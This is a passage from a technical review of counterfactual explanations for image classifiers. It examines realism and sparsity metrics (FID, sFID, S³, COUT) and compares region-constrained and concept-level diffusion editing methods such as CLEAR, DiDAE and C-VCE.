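| FiRe | Classifier gradient | At every step, with one growing mask and one soft mask | Yes, outside the last soft mask |

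## Does a sparser edit cost realism?

Whether a sparser edit looks less realistic depends on how sparse it is. Edits that put most of their change into a few scattered pixels look less natural, and edits confined to too small a region more often fail to change the classifier's decision. Short of these extremes, published realism scores usually improve as the edited area shrinks. But these scores usually compare whole images, and most of a sparse counterfactual is still the original photograph, so part of the improvement comes from the unedited area.

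### Four scores

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, is the usual measure of realism. It compares two sets of pictures, here the edited images and a set of real photographs. A network called InceptionV3 describes each picture with a list of features, and the score is

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the average feature list of the real photographs, $\Sigma_r$ describes how their features vary together, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the same quantities for the edited images. With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the photographs have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the edits have an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, FID is $(5 - 6)^2 + (2 - 1.5)^2 = 1.25$. A lower FID is better.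 FID also depends on the number of images, so scores from different experiments are hard to compare.

Papers on counterfactuals often compare the edited images with the same photographs they were made from. Split FID (sFID) avoids this by randomly dividing the photographs into two halves, comparing the edited versions of one half with the originals of the other, and averaging the result over ten repetitions.

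S³ measures how similar the edited image is to the original. The SimSiam network turns each image into a list of features, and S³ is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It equals 1 when nothing has changed.

COUT, short for counterfactual transition, is meant to measure sparsity. Saeed Khorram and Li Fuxin introduced it in 2022. As Sobieski and colleagues describe it, one starts with the original image and transplants pixels from the edited image in $N$ steps, beginning with the pixels that changed most. The classifier scores every intermediate image. For any class $j$, the average score along the way is

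$$A_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\tfrac12\big(p(j\mid x^{(n)})+p(j\mid x^{(n+1)})\big),$$

and COUT is $A_k-A_c$, where $k$ is the target class and $c$ the original class. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* gives the same difference, with a range from −1 to 1.

Suppose that over four steps the target class scores 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, while the original class scores 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The averages are 0.75 and 0.225, so COUT is 0.525. The first batch of pixels caused most of the change in both scores. Now suppose that another edit reaches the same final scores more slowly, with 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for the target class and 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 for the original. Its COUT is 0.325 − 0.625 = −0.30, although the classifier ends up just as confident in the target class.

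Implementing COUT directly from the formula in Sobieski and colleagues' appendix would give incorrect scores, because the formula has a minus sign inside the sum where the average needs a plus. With the minus, the intermediate scores cancel out, and both examples would score −0.2.

### Pixel budgets

Boreiko and colleagues compared the realism of edits under their three distance budgets. Because FID favours a method that changes nothing when the inputs are ordinary test photographs, they also edited photographs from ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, which lie outside ImageNet's distribution. These images score badly if left unchanged, and an edit must make them more like ImageNet photographs to score well. The table gives FID for both kinds of input.

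| Robust classifier | Photographs edited | $l_1$ | $l_{1.5}$ | $l_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | ImageNet | 13.6 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| | Outside the distribution | 41.6 | 24.3 | 22.8 |
| | Average | 27.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 |
| With extra training | ImageNet | 9.6 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| | Outside the distribution | 35.7 | 22.6 | 23.1 |
| | Average | 22.6 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

The $l_1$ edits, which are the sparsest, have the worst FID score in every row. On ordinary photographs, the way FID is calculated can't explain this, because it gives better scores to edits that leave most of the picture unchanged. The result is consistent with the single pixels in unnatural colours that Boreiko and colleagues saw in these edits.

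The case for $l_{1.5}$ over $l_2$ is much weaker. The $l_{1.5}$ edits are more realistic on both kinds of photograph only for the classifier with extra training, where they lead by 0.7 in the average. For the other classifier, $l_2$ leads by 0.8, so the results only partly support Boreiko and colleagues' claim that $l_{1.5}$ edits are more realistic on both kinds. They also chose the budgets of 400, 50 and 12 because these worked well on most images, and a different choice might reverse a gap this small. People's ratings of realism, which a later section examines, give $l_{1.5}$ somewhat better support.

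The photographs from outside the distribution also bias the score. A small edit leaves them looking unlike the distribution, so it scores poorly even if it is flawless. The $l_1$ budget allows little change to the picture as a whole, which may partly explain its scores of 41.6 and 35.7. Averaging the scores for the two kinds of photograph combines opposing biases, but they won't necessarily cancel. Boreiko and colleagues chose the average because it agreed best with their impression of the images.

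### Regions of different sizes

Smaller edits get better scores when the generator fills in a compact region. Sobieski and colleagues edited about 2,000 ImageNet photographs for each pair of classes, in both directions, and let the region cover 10%, 20% or 30% of the image.

| Classes | Area | FID | sFID | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 10% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 94.7% |
| | 20% | 9.5 | 17.4 | 97.4% |
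| | 30% | 13.0 | 20.4 | 99.7% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 10% | 17.2 | 26.6 | 100.0% |
| | 20% | 23.4 | 32.4 | 99.9% |
| | 30% | 30.2 | 39.2 | 100.0% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 10% | 23.0 | 40.0 | 100.0% |
| | 20% | 31.3 | 48.1 | 100.0% |
| | 30% | 41.1 | 56.3 | 100.0% |

The classifier's guidance was twice as strong at 10% as at the other two sizes, so only the comparison between 20% and 30% isolates the effect of area. Enlarging the edited region from 20% to 30% of the image raised FID by 29% to 37%, depending on the classes. It raised the flip rate by 2.3 percentage points for zebras and sorrels and by at most 0.1 points for the other classes.

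What the region covers matters at least as much as its size. When Sobieski and colleagues held the area at 20% and kept the guidance constant, FID on zebras and sorrels ranged from 7.5 to 15.2 across the 11 attribution methods they tried, a wider spread than between regions of 10% and 30%. Grad-CAM, for example, had both a worse FID than integrated gradients (14.1 against 9.5) and a lower flip rate (87.1% against 97.4%).

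When the region was the outline of the whole animal, FID rose to 32.8, two and a half times its value for the 30% regions, and the flip rate was 98.9%. Sobieski and colleagues nevertheless call the increase slight. They attribute it mainly to the difficulty of redrawing complex objects and to the smaller number of images left after they discarded very large outlines.

Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of area more cleanly by varying one setting of CLEAR at a time as it edited smiles in portraits. They started the mask from the top 3%, 5% or 8% of pixels.

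| Pixels selected | FID | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.12 | 0.42 | 88.0% |
| 5% | 2.18 | 0.65 | 99.6% |
| 8% | 2.63 | 0.67 | 99.6% |

Going from 8% to 5% improved FID without losing any flips. Going from 5% to 3% improved FID by only 0.06, and nearly 12 in every 100 edits no longer produced a flip.

Realism does get worse if the generator has too little freedom inside the region. The starting noise level controls this freedom, since less noise preserves more of the original. On the same smile task, *FiRe* reports an FID of 5.37 at a noise level of 0.2, 1.98 at 0.4 and 8.14 at 0.6. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern with CLEAR, whose FID was 3.40 with little noise, 2.18 with the default amount and 5.42 with a lot. In both tests, the flip rate also fell to about 87% at the lowest noise level. The generator probably can't build a natural-looking smile from so little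 noise, and the classifier's guidance then leaves artifacts on a mouth that has barely changed. Noise level is not sparsity, but realism was best between the extremes, as it was with pixel budgets.

### Comparing methods

The table below collects results for zebras and sorrels with an ordinary ResNet50. ECED is the latent method that adjusts its decoder for each photograph, and LDCE is the method from *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*. Each has two variants, and the table shows the ECED variant with the lower FID and the LDCE variant with the higher flip rate.

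| Method | FID | sFID | S³ | COUT | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 33.1 | 43.9 | 0.62 | −0.21 | 57.8% |
| ACE, $l_1$ penalty | 84.5 | 122.7 | 0.92 | −0.45 | 47.0% |
| ACE, $l_2$ penalty | 67.7 | 98.4 | 0.90 | −0.25 | 81.0% |
| LDCE | 84.2 | 107.2 | 0.78 | −0.06 | 88.0% |
| FastDiME | 96.5 | 103.5 | 0.22 | −0.44 | 14.0% |
| Region-constrained, 10% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 94.7% |
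| ECED | 33.0 | 45.2 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 98.0% |
| MaskDiME (2026) | 32.5 | 39.7 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 99.7% |
| CLEAR (2026) | 24.3 | 31.3 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 99.9% |

These figures come from separate experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. Sobieski and colleagues ran DVCE themselves but copied the scores for ACE and LDCE from an earlier paper, and the two papers from 2026 copied most of the older scores.

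The large differences are still informative. In Augustin and colleagues' comparison, DVCE's edits were more realistic than the earlier sparse edits but much further from the original. The table suggests that the main reason for the greater realism was DVCE's image generator, which the earlier method lacked, rather than the larger changes. Sobieski and colleagues' edits stay closer to the original than DVCE's and have a quarter of its FID, so greater realism doesn't require a larger change when a generator produces the edit.

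Closeness to the original doesn't guarantee realism either. CLEAR and MaskDiME have higher S³ scores than the region-constrained method, but their FID is three to four times as high. ACE with an $l_1$ penalty has an S³ of 0.92 but a very poor FID and a flip rate below one half. For the other two class pairs, the region-constrained method again has the lowest FID (17.2 and 23.0), and CLEAR has the second lowest (21.6 and 26.7).

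How much of an image has to change also depends on which decision is being changed. According to Guo and colleagues, ACE with an $l_1$ penalty has an FID of 1.02 when it edits street scenes to switch a driving model's output between "forward" and "slow down", 3.21 when it edits smiles, and 84.5 when it edits between zebras and sorrels. The datasets differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a traffic light or a mouth takes up far less of a picture than a zebra's stripes. A method may therefore do well on portraits because the task is easy.

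### Copied pixels and realism scores

When Zeng and colleagues left out CLEAR's last step, which copies back the original pixels outside the mask, FID on smiles was 3.52 instead of 2.18. The flip rate was 99.6% either way. Copying changes nothing inside the mask, so it lowered FID by more than a third without making the smile any more natural. Guo and colleagues warn that FID may be biased when large parts of an image are unmodified.

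Split FID (sFID) removes part of this advantage. *FiRe* reports that adding its masks to a version that could edit the whole portrait lowered FID by 15.2 points, from 19.13 to 3.97, but lowered sFID by only 5.9, from 30.2 to 24.3. The gap between DiME, which repaints everything, and ACE also shrinks on these portraits, from 14.9 points by FID to 7.5 by sFID. The difference Sobieski and colleagues found between region sizes shrinks less. Going from 10% to 30% on zebras and sorrels adds 5.0 points to FID and 4.2 to sFID.

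Splitting the photographs removes only part of the bias. It prevents a comparison of each edited image with its own original, but an unedited photograph from one half still resembles the other half about as closely as any picture could. A method that changed nothing would therefore still get the best sFID. One that changed a tiny patch very badly would match that score or come close, because the rest of each picture is a real photograph. The same applies to edits of random regions, which a later section discusses. Their FID was even lower, and Sobieski and colleagues suspect this is because the generator often left much of the region unchanged.

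Another remedy is to check whether the result looks like the target class. *CounterFlow* (2026) reports two FID scores, one against images of the target class and one against the source images. Leaving zebra photographs unedited gives a perfect source score but a poor target score when the target is sorrels. Replacing them with unrelated photographs of sorrels gives a good target score but would usually take each image far from its source. On both MNIST digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a version trained on randomly paired examples did worse on both scores than one trained on similar pairs. On CIFAR-10 it was mostly the source score that worsened, which a single FID couldn't have shown.

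Even with two scores, both measure the whole image. One could test whether a small edit is realistic by cropping the edited part and comparing it with the same part of real photographs of the target class, such as an edited mouth with real mouths. None of the scores in the tables does this.

### What COUT measures

COUT seems better suited to the question, because an unedited image scores badly. If the original class has a probability of 0.9 and the target 0.1 throughout, COUT is −0.8. But it doesn't measure the size of an edit. In Guo and colleagues' tests on smiles, a version of MaskDiME without any mask had the highest COUT (0.96) and an FID of 15.94. The complete method had a COUT of 0.87 and an FID of 0.71. In Zeng and colleagues' test of area, COUT fell from 0.67 to 0.42 as the region got smaller.

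The "sparsity" score COUT combines how early the decision changes with how strongly it changes. Stronger guidance makes the classifier more confident in the target class, which raises $A_k$ and lowers $A_c$ even if the edit becomes larger. When Zeng and colleagues raised the guidance limit from 4 to 8 and then to 12, COUT rose from 0.44 to 0.65 and 0.72, while FID went from 2.21 to 2.18 and then jumped to 5.82. Stopping early makes an edit sparser in the ordinary sense, but in *FiRe* it lowered COUT from 0.66 to 0.62, while improving FID from 3.47 to 1.98 and sFID from 22.9 to 17.9.

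COUT also depends on the step size. Sobieski and colleagues' definition doesn't specify whether the steps run through all the pixels of the image or only the changed ones. If they run through all the pixels, an edit to 10% of the image is complete after a tenth of the steps. Suppose the edit raises the target class's probability from 0 to 1 and lowers the original class's from 1 to 0. COUT is then at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even if the decision changes only when the last edited pixel is added. For an edit to 30% of the image, the minimum is 0.4. A high COUT would then partly reflect the mask's small size, and wouldn't show that the decision depended on a few pixels within it.

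COUT therefore needs to be read alongside the flip rate and the edited area. Researchers working on portraits count altered attributes to measure how few meaningful changes an edit makes, as the next section discusses.

### Realism that comes from the generator

Sobieski and colleagues also replaced their bridge model with three other generators, keeping the rule for choosing the region and adapting the guidance to each. On zebras and sorrels, FID rose from between 8.0 and 13.0 to between 42.5 and 63.8. Two of the generators were slow, so the researchers tested them on fewer images, which may have raised their FID. But the third, DDRM, edited about 2,000 images, as the bridge model did, and still had an FID of 42.5. Its flip rate of 99.6% and COUT of 0.72 on the same classifier were close to the original method's, so the loss of realism reflects the generator rather than the classifier.

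Even a very good generator can produce misleading explanations. Sobieski and colleagues point out that an ImageNet classifier learns from about 1 million photographs, while the large generator Stable Diffusion learned from 5 billion. Stable Diffusion can therefore add details that look realistic to a person but were absent from the classifier's training data, and the classifier's response to them may be arbitrary. To avoid this mismatch, Sobieski and colleagues use a generator trained on the same photographs as the classifier. However, the generator still determines any details that the classifier's output doesn't constrain.

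Boreiko and colleagues, who used no generator, wrote that they aimed to explain the classifier, not to produce the best-looking images. Ugly edits may show that the classifier has learned only a crude representation of the target class, but they would worsen the FID score.

Adversarial examples, by contrast, would probably score very well on FID and S³ and have a flip rate near 100%. None of these three metrics was designed to distinguish an explanation from an attack. Good scores are useful, but they need to be accompanied by evidence that the edit contains something a person can recognise and the classifier relies on.

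### The price in flips

It is easier to show that sparser edits flip fewer predictions than that they look less realistic, because flips can be counted by running the classifier, and copied background can't inflate the count. Flips became less frequent when Zeng and colleagues shrank the mask from 5% to 3%, and sparser edits also produced fewer flips in Sobieski and colleagues' results for zebras and sorrels. In ACE, the $l_1$ penalty, which favours sparser changes, had a lower flip rate than the $l_2$ penalty on all three pairs of ImageNet classes: 47% against 81%, 77% against 95%, and 85% against 97%. FID was better with $l_1$ on two of the three pairs.

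A sparser edit doesn't always lower the flip rate. On portraits of 128 by 128 pixels, ACE's flip rate for smiles was higher with the $l_1$ penalty (97.6%) than with $l_2$ (84.3%), and on portraits of 256 by 256 pixels it was 95.0% with both. Stronger guidance can also make up for a small region. When Zeng and colleagues doubled the guidance limit, their flip rate rose from 93.5% to 99.6% with no loss of realism. Raising the limit by another half barely improved the flip rate and more than doubled FID.

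Up to a point, making an edit sparser removes only changes that the decision didn't need. *FiRe*'s flip rate stayed at 99.9% when it began to stop early. On smiles, Guo and colleagues' masks lowered FID from 15.94 to 0.71, and every edit still flipped the label. How sparse an edit can get before flips begin to fail depends on the classes. Changing 5% of the pixels was enough for nearly every smile, while changing 10% left about one in twenty zebra or sorrel images with its original label.

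## Is an edit of few pixels also an edit of few concepts?

An edit of few pixels is not necessarily an edit of few concepts, as the earlier example of darkened hair showed. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, call an edit sparse if it changes a minimal set of attributes. By that definition, rotating a whole photograph by ninety degrees is sparse, even though it changes nearly every pixel. Similarly, hospitals stain tissue samples differently, so a change of hospital affects the colour of the entire microscope image.

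An edit of few pixels can change several concepts. Redrawing a small patch around the eyes and mouth can make a face look older, more masculine and less cheerful at once. MaskDiME uses small masks, yet its smile edits change 2.78 attributes on average. The attributes come from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels each. Some labels overlap, such as "smiling" and "mouth slightly open", so fewer distinct concepts may have changed.

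### A dataset with four known factors

With real photographs, people can disagree about how many concepts an edit has changed. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues avoided this problem with a synthetic dataset called Square. Each image shows a small square on a plain background, and four factors determine it: the square's brightness, its horizontal position, its vertical position, and the background's brightness. The classifier must judge the square's brightness, but in the training images the background's brightness almost always predicts the correct answer. Because the background covers far more pixels, the classifier learns to rely on it instead.

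A counterfactual that exposes this fault has to change the background, which is one factor but most of the image. ACE, which favours few changed pixels, had a flip rate of only 3.4% on Square. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues' own method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), flipped every image, although it also penalises pixel changes and, like ACE, restores original pixels with RePaint. The table shows what happened when they removed parts of SCE. The sparsity score, defined below, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when an edit changes fewer of the four factors.

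| Method | Flip rate | Sparsity score |
|---|---|---|
| SCE, complete | 100% | 95.4 |
| SCE without the pixel penalty and RePaint | 100% | 61.7 |
| SCE without smoothing | 2% | 100.0 |
| ACE | 3.4% | 99.5 |

SCE takes its gradients from a smoothed copy of the classifier, which is trained to respond more gradually to changes in the image. Without this smoothing, SCE failed about as badly as ACE, so the pixel penalty is probably not why ACE failed. Removing the pixel penalty and RePaint also made SCE's edits much less sparse in concepts. On Square, pixel sparsity and concept sparsity support each other because the square and the background occupy separate areas, so a mask that protects one area also protects one factor.

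The two methods with the highest scores almost never succeeded. The score covers only successful edits, so a method can get a nearly perfect average from a few easy images.

### The smallest change and the sparsest change

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues' example of a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious" shows why a minimal edit may not be sparse. Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of four attributes, the mouth (weight 3), cheeks (2), eyes (2) and brow (1), and must rise by 0.9 for the label to become "smiling". These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general.

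| Edit | Mouth, cheeks, eyes, brow | $l_2$ distance | $l_1$ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest by $l_2$ | 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Mouth only, just enough | 0.30, 0, 0, 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Mouth only, clearly visible | 1.00, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As with pixels, the $l_2$ distance spreads the change out, while the $l_1$ distance concentrates it on the mouth when measured over attributes rather than pixels. A viewer of the $l_2$ edit would see a face that differs slightly all over and couldn't tell what mattered.

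Choosing the edit with the smallest distance, by either measure, would rule out the last one, the clear change to the mouth that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues prefer. That edit alters the image more than is needed to flip the classifier's decision, which makes the explanation easier to read but hides how close the original image was to the decision boundary.

Rodríguez and colleagues had already put a penalty on attributes into their method, DiVE. DiVE trains an encoder and a decoder so that, ideally, each number in the code between them stands for one concept. It then looks for a change $\varepsilon$ to the code that alters the classifier's decision, with the penalty

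$$\|x_0-x\|_1+\gamma\,\|\varepsilon\|_1.$$

The first part limits the change to the pixels, the second limits the change to the code, and $\gamma$ sets their relative weight. The word "ideally" is the weak point, because Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that one can't in general recover the true underlying factors from images alone.

The DiVE paper also points out that a sparse edit can be trivial. If a smile classifier fails to detect a smile, a method can fix the error by making the smile bigger. That changes only one concept, but it doesn't explain the error. DiVE can therefore hold the most influential parts of the latent code fixed, so that the search has to change other attributes, such as hair colour. The result may reveal a bias in the classifier that the sparsest edit would have missed.

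### Counting and scoring the changes

The simplest measure of concept sparsity is the average number of attributes an edit changes. To count them, a separate network called the oracle labels each portrait before and after the edit. In Jeanneret and colleagues' comparison of edits to apparent age, DiME switched 3.13 labels on average, DiVE 4.58 and an older method called xGEM+ 6.70. The measure is crude because a rise in an attribute's probability from 49% to 51% counts as a change, but a rise from 51% to 99% does not.

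Jeanneret and colleagues use this measure but warn that it gives a false sense of security. Many attributes occur together in ordinary portraits, but the measure treats them as independent and relies on an oracle trained on such portraits to recognise each one separately. An oracle that has learned to associate makeup with youth may report a change in age when only the makeup has changed. Jeanneret and colleagues also propose Correlation Difference, a measure that tests whether counterfactuals reveal subtle correlations that the classifier has learned.

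Both papers by Bender's group replace the count with a score. Let $\Delta$ be the list of changes that an encoder finds in $d$ attributes. The 2025 score is

$$S_{2025}=1-\frac{\operatorname{avg}(|\Delta|)}{\max(|\Delta|)},$$

where the average leaves out the largest change. Bender, Kunz and colleagues use the Hoyer score:

$$S_{\text{Hoyer}}=\frac{\sqrt d-\|\Delta\|_1/\|\Delta\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}.$$

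Both scores equal 1 if a single attribute changes and 0 if all attributes change equally. For the changes (3, 1, 0, 0), the average of the three smaller changes is 1/3, so the 2025 score is $1-(1/3)/3\approx 0.89$. The Hoyer score is $2-4/\sqrt{10}\approx 0.74$. The table shows some variations.

| Changes | 2025 score | Hoyer score |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 0.03, 0.01, 0, 0 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
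| 3, 3, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| 3, 1 (encoder with two attributes) | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 3, 1 and 38 zeros (encoder with 40 attributes) | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Neither score depends on the overall size of the edit. Dividing every change by 100 leaves both scores the same, so an edit too faint to see can score as well as a clear one. This is a drawback for researchers who want edits to be pronounced.

Both scores also depend heavily on the encoder. The same changes of 3 and 1 have a Hoyer score of 0.36, 0.74 or 0.95, depending on how many other attributes the encoder has. The 2025 portrait experiments used an encoder with 40 attributes. The 2026 experiments used one with two, blondness and maleness, so a change in makeup or age counts only if it affects one of those readings. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even for the same method.

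A list of which attributes changed, and by how much, is more informative than a single score. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) report for each counterfactual how much each image descriptor changed, and they combine these numbers over many images to find the features that drive the classifier overall. But the list still omits anything that the descriptors don't cover.

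### Moving one direction of a dictionary

Pixel masks can't separate concepts that affect the same pixels. Hair colour and apparent sex both affect the hair, for example, so no mask could allow edits to one while protecting the other. Bender, Kunz and colleagues therefore edit the concepts directly, using a method called Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders (DiDAE).

1. A pretrained network with fixed weights turns the image into a representation $z$, a list of several hundred numbers.
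2. A dictionary supplies directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ in the space of representations. Each image has a coefficient $c_k$ for each direction, so that $z\approx\bar z+\sum_k c_k v_k$, where $\bar z$ is the average representation.
3. DiDAE changes one coefficient from $c_k$ to $c_k'$, which gives $z'=z+(c_k'-c_k)\,v_k$.
4. A diffusion model draws the image that corresponds to $z'$. To preserve pose, layout and texture, DiDAE first computes the noise from which the model would reproduce the original image, and then reuses that noise with the new representation.

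DiDAE moves the coefficient to either its highest or its lowest value in a set of validation images. This produces the clear change that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues asked for, while keeping the coefficient within the range found in the data.

The classifier determines which limit to use. DiDAE approximates the classifier by a linear function $P(z)=w^\top z+b$, whose sign gives the class. Changing coefficient $k$ by $\delta$ changes $P$ by $\delta\,w^\top v_k$, so the edit reaches the boundary at

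$$\delta^\star=-\frac{P(z)}{w^\top v_k}.$$

If $P(z)=2$ and $w^\top v_k=-0.5$, the coefficient has to rise by 4 to reach the boundary. Suppose it starts at 1 and the highest observed value is 6. DiDAE raises it by 5, and $P$ falls to −0.5, crossing the boundary. If the highest observed value were 4, the coefficient could rise by only 3 and $P$ would stop at 0.5, so changing this concept alone wouldn't be enough.

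DiDAE is fast because it does not run a search. On Square, it produced about 48 counterfactuals per second, while DiME, ACE and SCE each produced 0.02 or 0.03.

The dictionary determines what counts as one concept. If the training images have labels, DiDAE can match one direction to each label and keep these directions at right angles. Without labels, it can use the directions along which the representations vary most. On Square, these directions separated the two brightnesses, but some directions changed horizontal and vertical position together. A third option is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns many more directions than the representation has numbers and describes each image with only a few of them.

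A single direction may not correspond to a single concept that a person would recognise. *Explaining in Style* (2021), which presents an earlier method for editing one attribute at a time, requires that people can recognise what each coordinate does. People can easily understand a coordinate from a few examples if it always dilates a cat's pupils, but not if it dilates the pupils in some images and shortens the ears in others.

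Bender, Kunz and colleagues compared DiDAE with five other methods on three tasks. The table shows Hoyer scores in percent, for successful edits only. DAE, one of the five, uses a single direction of change for each classifier. It has no meaningful score on Square because it did not flip the classifier's prediction for any image there.

| Method | Square | Hair colour in portraits | Tumours in tissue images |
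|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | No successful edits | 20.8 | 16.4 |
| DiME | 78.6 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| ACE | 78.3 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| FastDiME | 87.7 | 35.3 | 38.4 |
| SCE | 84.0 | 29.5 | 16.3 |
| DiDAE | 75.5 | 61.1 | 31.5 |

The first two tasks fit the argument about overlap. DiDAE had the lowest score of the methods that flipped any images on Square, where masks can separate the factors, and the highest score on portraits, where they can't. However, Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that the portrait test favoured DiDAE, because the encoder that measured the changes learned from the same labels as DiDAE's dictionary. On the tissue images, where the dictionary used no labels, DiME and FastDiME scored higher than DiDAE. The staining affects the whole image there, so overlap alone can't explain the ranking. DiME, ACE and SCE had only one run each on the portraits and the tissue images, so these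 comparisons are less certain.

Changing a single concept often fails to flip the decision. The researchers had trained the portrait classifier on images in which hair colour and sex almost always went together, and it relied on both. If an edit changes only the hair, the face still counts towards the original class, and the decision flips only about half the time. In one run, 53% of DiDAE's attempts flipped it. A failed attempt can still be useful to someone studying the classifier, because it suggests that hair colour alone wasn't enough to change the decision.

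### A concept layer inside the generator

Oueslati and colleagues build the concepts into the diffusion model. In their method, C-VCE, the first half of the denoising network compresses the noisy image, a middle layer predicts the probability of each named concept, and the second half uses these probabilities to predict the noise. The network learns to predict concepts and noise together from labelled portraits. To add a smile, a user sets "smiling" to 1 in the middle layer, which steers the denoising towards a smiling face.

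C-VCE strengthens the effect by comparing two noise predictions, one with the user's concepts $c'$ and one with the concepts that the network inferred for itself:

$$\epsilon^{(w)}=(1+w)\,\epsilon(c')-w\,\epsilon(\varnothing).$$

If the two predictions for some value are 0.5 and 0.3 and the weight $w$ is 3, the result is $4\times0.5-3\times0.3=1.1$. This increases the difference from the second prediction from 0.2 to 0.8.

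On its own, this could change the whole face, so C-VCE adds a mask $M$. At each step it computes the gradient of the target concept's probability and keeps the positions where the gradient exceeds a tenth of its largest absolute value. Inside the mask, the image follows $\epsilon^{(w)}$. Outside it, C-VCE replaces the prediction with

$$\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0}{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}},$$

which is the noise that separates the current image $x_t$ from the original $x_0$. Removing this noise leads back to the original. Like CLEAR, C-VCE works on a compressed version of the photograph, but its algorithm doesn't copy the original pixels back at the end, so small differences can remain outside the mask.

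C-VCE thus limits both concepts and area. In a test that added smiles to portraits, its edits were at an $l_1$ distance of 0.0156 from the originals, compared with 0.0227 for a version of DVCE that also works on compressed images. The flip rates were 97.9% and 99.8%, respectively. The distances support the claim that C-VCE changes the pixels less. But Oueslati and colleagues don't report how many attributes changed, so their main comparison doesn't show whether the concept layer made the edits sparser in concepts. They tested C-VCE only on faces.

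### Concepts that are missing or move together

A method that edits named concepts can't isolate a concept missing from its list. DiDAE's dictionary for the portrait experiments contained two labelled concepts, blond hair and maleness. If the classifier had relied on a watermark, editing those two concepts would not have shown it. Boreiko and colleagues searched over pixels without such a list, which allowed watermarks to appear in their edits for Granny Smith apples.

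One reply is to use a much larger dictionary that nobody had to label. For ImageNet, Bender, Kunz and colleagues used a public sparse autoencoder with 6,144 directions, which led them to discover the classifier's reliance on rail tracks. A larger dictionary makes gaps less likely but doesn't rule them out, and its directions are harder to interpret. The researchers describe DiDAE as "a lens, not a source of semantics", since it can only show what the dictionary and the image generator provide.

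DiDAE ranks a dictionary's directions by their influence on a classifier, and it checks its edits to guard against misleading directions. It runs the real classifier on each finished image and recomputes the image's representation. An edit counts only if the decision has changed and the chosen coefficient has moved as intended. For a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats, the linear approximation predicted 309 flips for a direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire", but only four passed the check. For a water-jet direction, the approximation predicted 444 flips, while the real classifier produced 109, of which 92 passed the check.

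The check is valuable, but it covers only the chosen coefficient, and the others may have changed too. In a separate experiment on images of three-digit numbers, Bender, Kunz and colleagues used a stricter rule, keeping an edit only if exactly the chosen number had disappeared. The ImageNet ranking had no such rule, and edits along the rail-track direction often redrew the entire scene instead of adding rails. Such an edit changes one coefficient, most of the pixels and probably several concepts.

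C-VCE has more trouble with concepts that occur together. When Oueslati and colleagues used it to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA, it succeeded in 1.3% of cases, while the version of DVCE succeeded in 74.8%. When they used it to make women look male, it also removed their makeup. They regard this as a strength, because the edits are consistent with the training data. The failed beard edits still changed the portraits, with an $l_1$ distance of 0.0182 from the originals, more than the successful smile edits.

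An edit should arguably be allowed to change related concepts together. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) distinguishes the distance between the visible attributes of two images from the distance between the underlying variables that produced them. If age turns hair grey, an edit that makes a person older and greyer changes two attributes but may need only one underlying change. Counting changed attributes would penalise that edit and favour one that ages the face but leaves the hair implausibly dark.

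This argument holds when one feature causes another, but not when the two merely occur together in the data. An edit can make a woman look male without removing her makeup. If an edit does both and the classifier's decision changes, we can't tell which change mattered. Testing whether a classifier responds to beards independently of sex requires a picture of a woman with a beard, even if such pictures are rare in the training data.

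## Does a small successful edit show what the classifier relied on?

Confining an edit to one region makes it possible to attribute a change in label to that region. A classifier with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same pixels, so if two photographs differ only inside one region and get different labels, something in that region must have made the difference. This is true however the classifier works and however unrealistic the edit looks.

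Sobieski and colleagues apply the argument to the jay photograph described earlier, in which an unconstrained edit changed the head, feathers, branch and caption together. They make two new edits, one confined to the bird's head and the other to its body, and the classifier predicts "bulbul" both times. The first edit shows that changing the head was enough, whereas the unconstrained edit left four possible causes.

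Sobieski and colleagues go too far, though, when they say that an unconstrained edit allows no definite conclusion. One can restore the original caption, rerun the classifier and see whether the label returns to "jay". Four changes give 16 combinations, including the original and the full edit, so testing the other 14 would show which changes mattered. But this works only if the changes are easy to separate, and methods such as DiME alter every pixel a little. Fixing the region in advance avoids this problem.

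### Enough to change the label, but not the reason for it

A small successful edit shows only that the new content was enough to change the label when the rest of the photograph stayed the same. It doesn't follow that the classifier chose the original label because of what the edited region used to contain.

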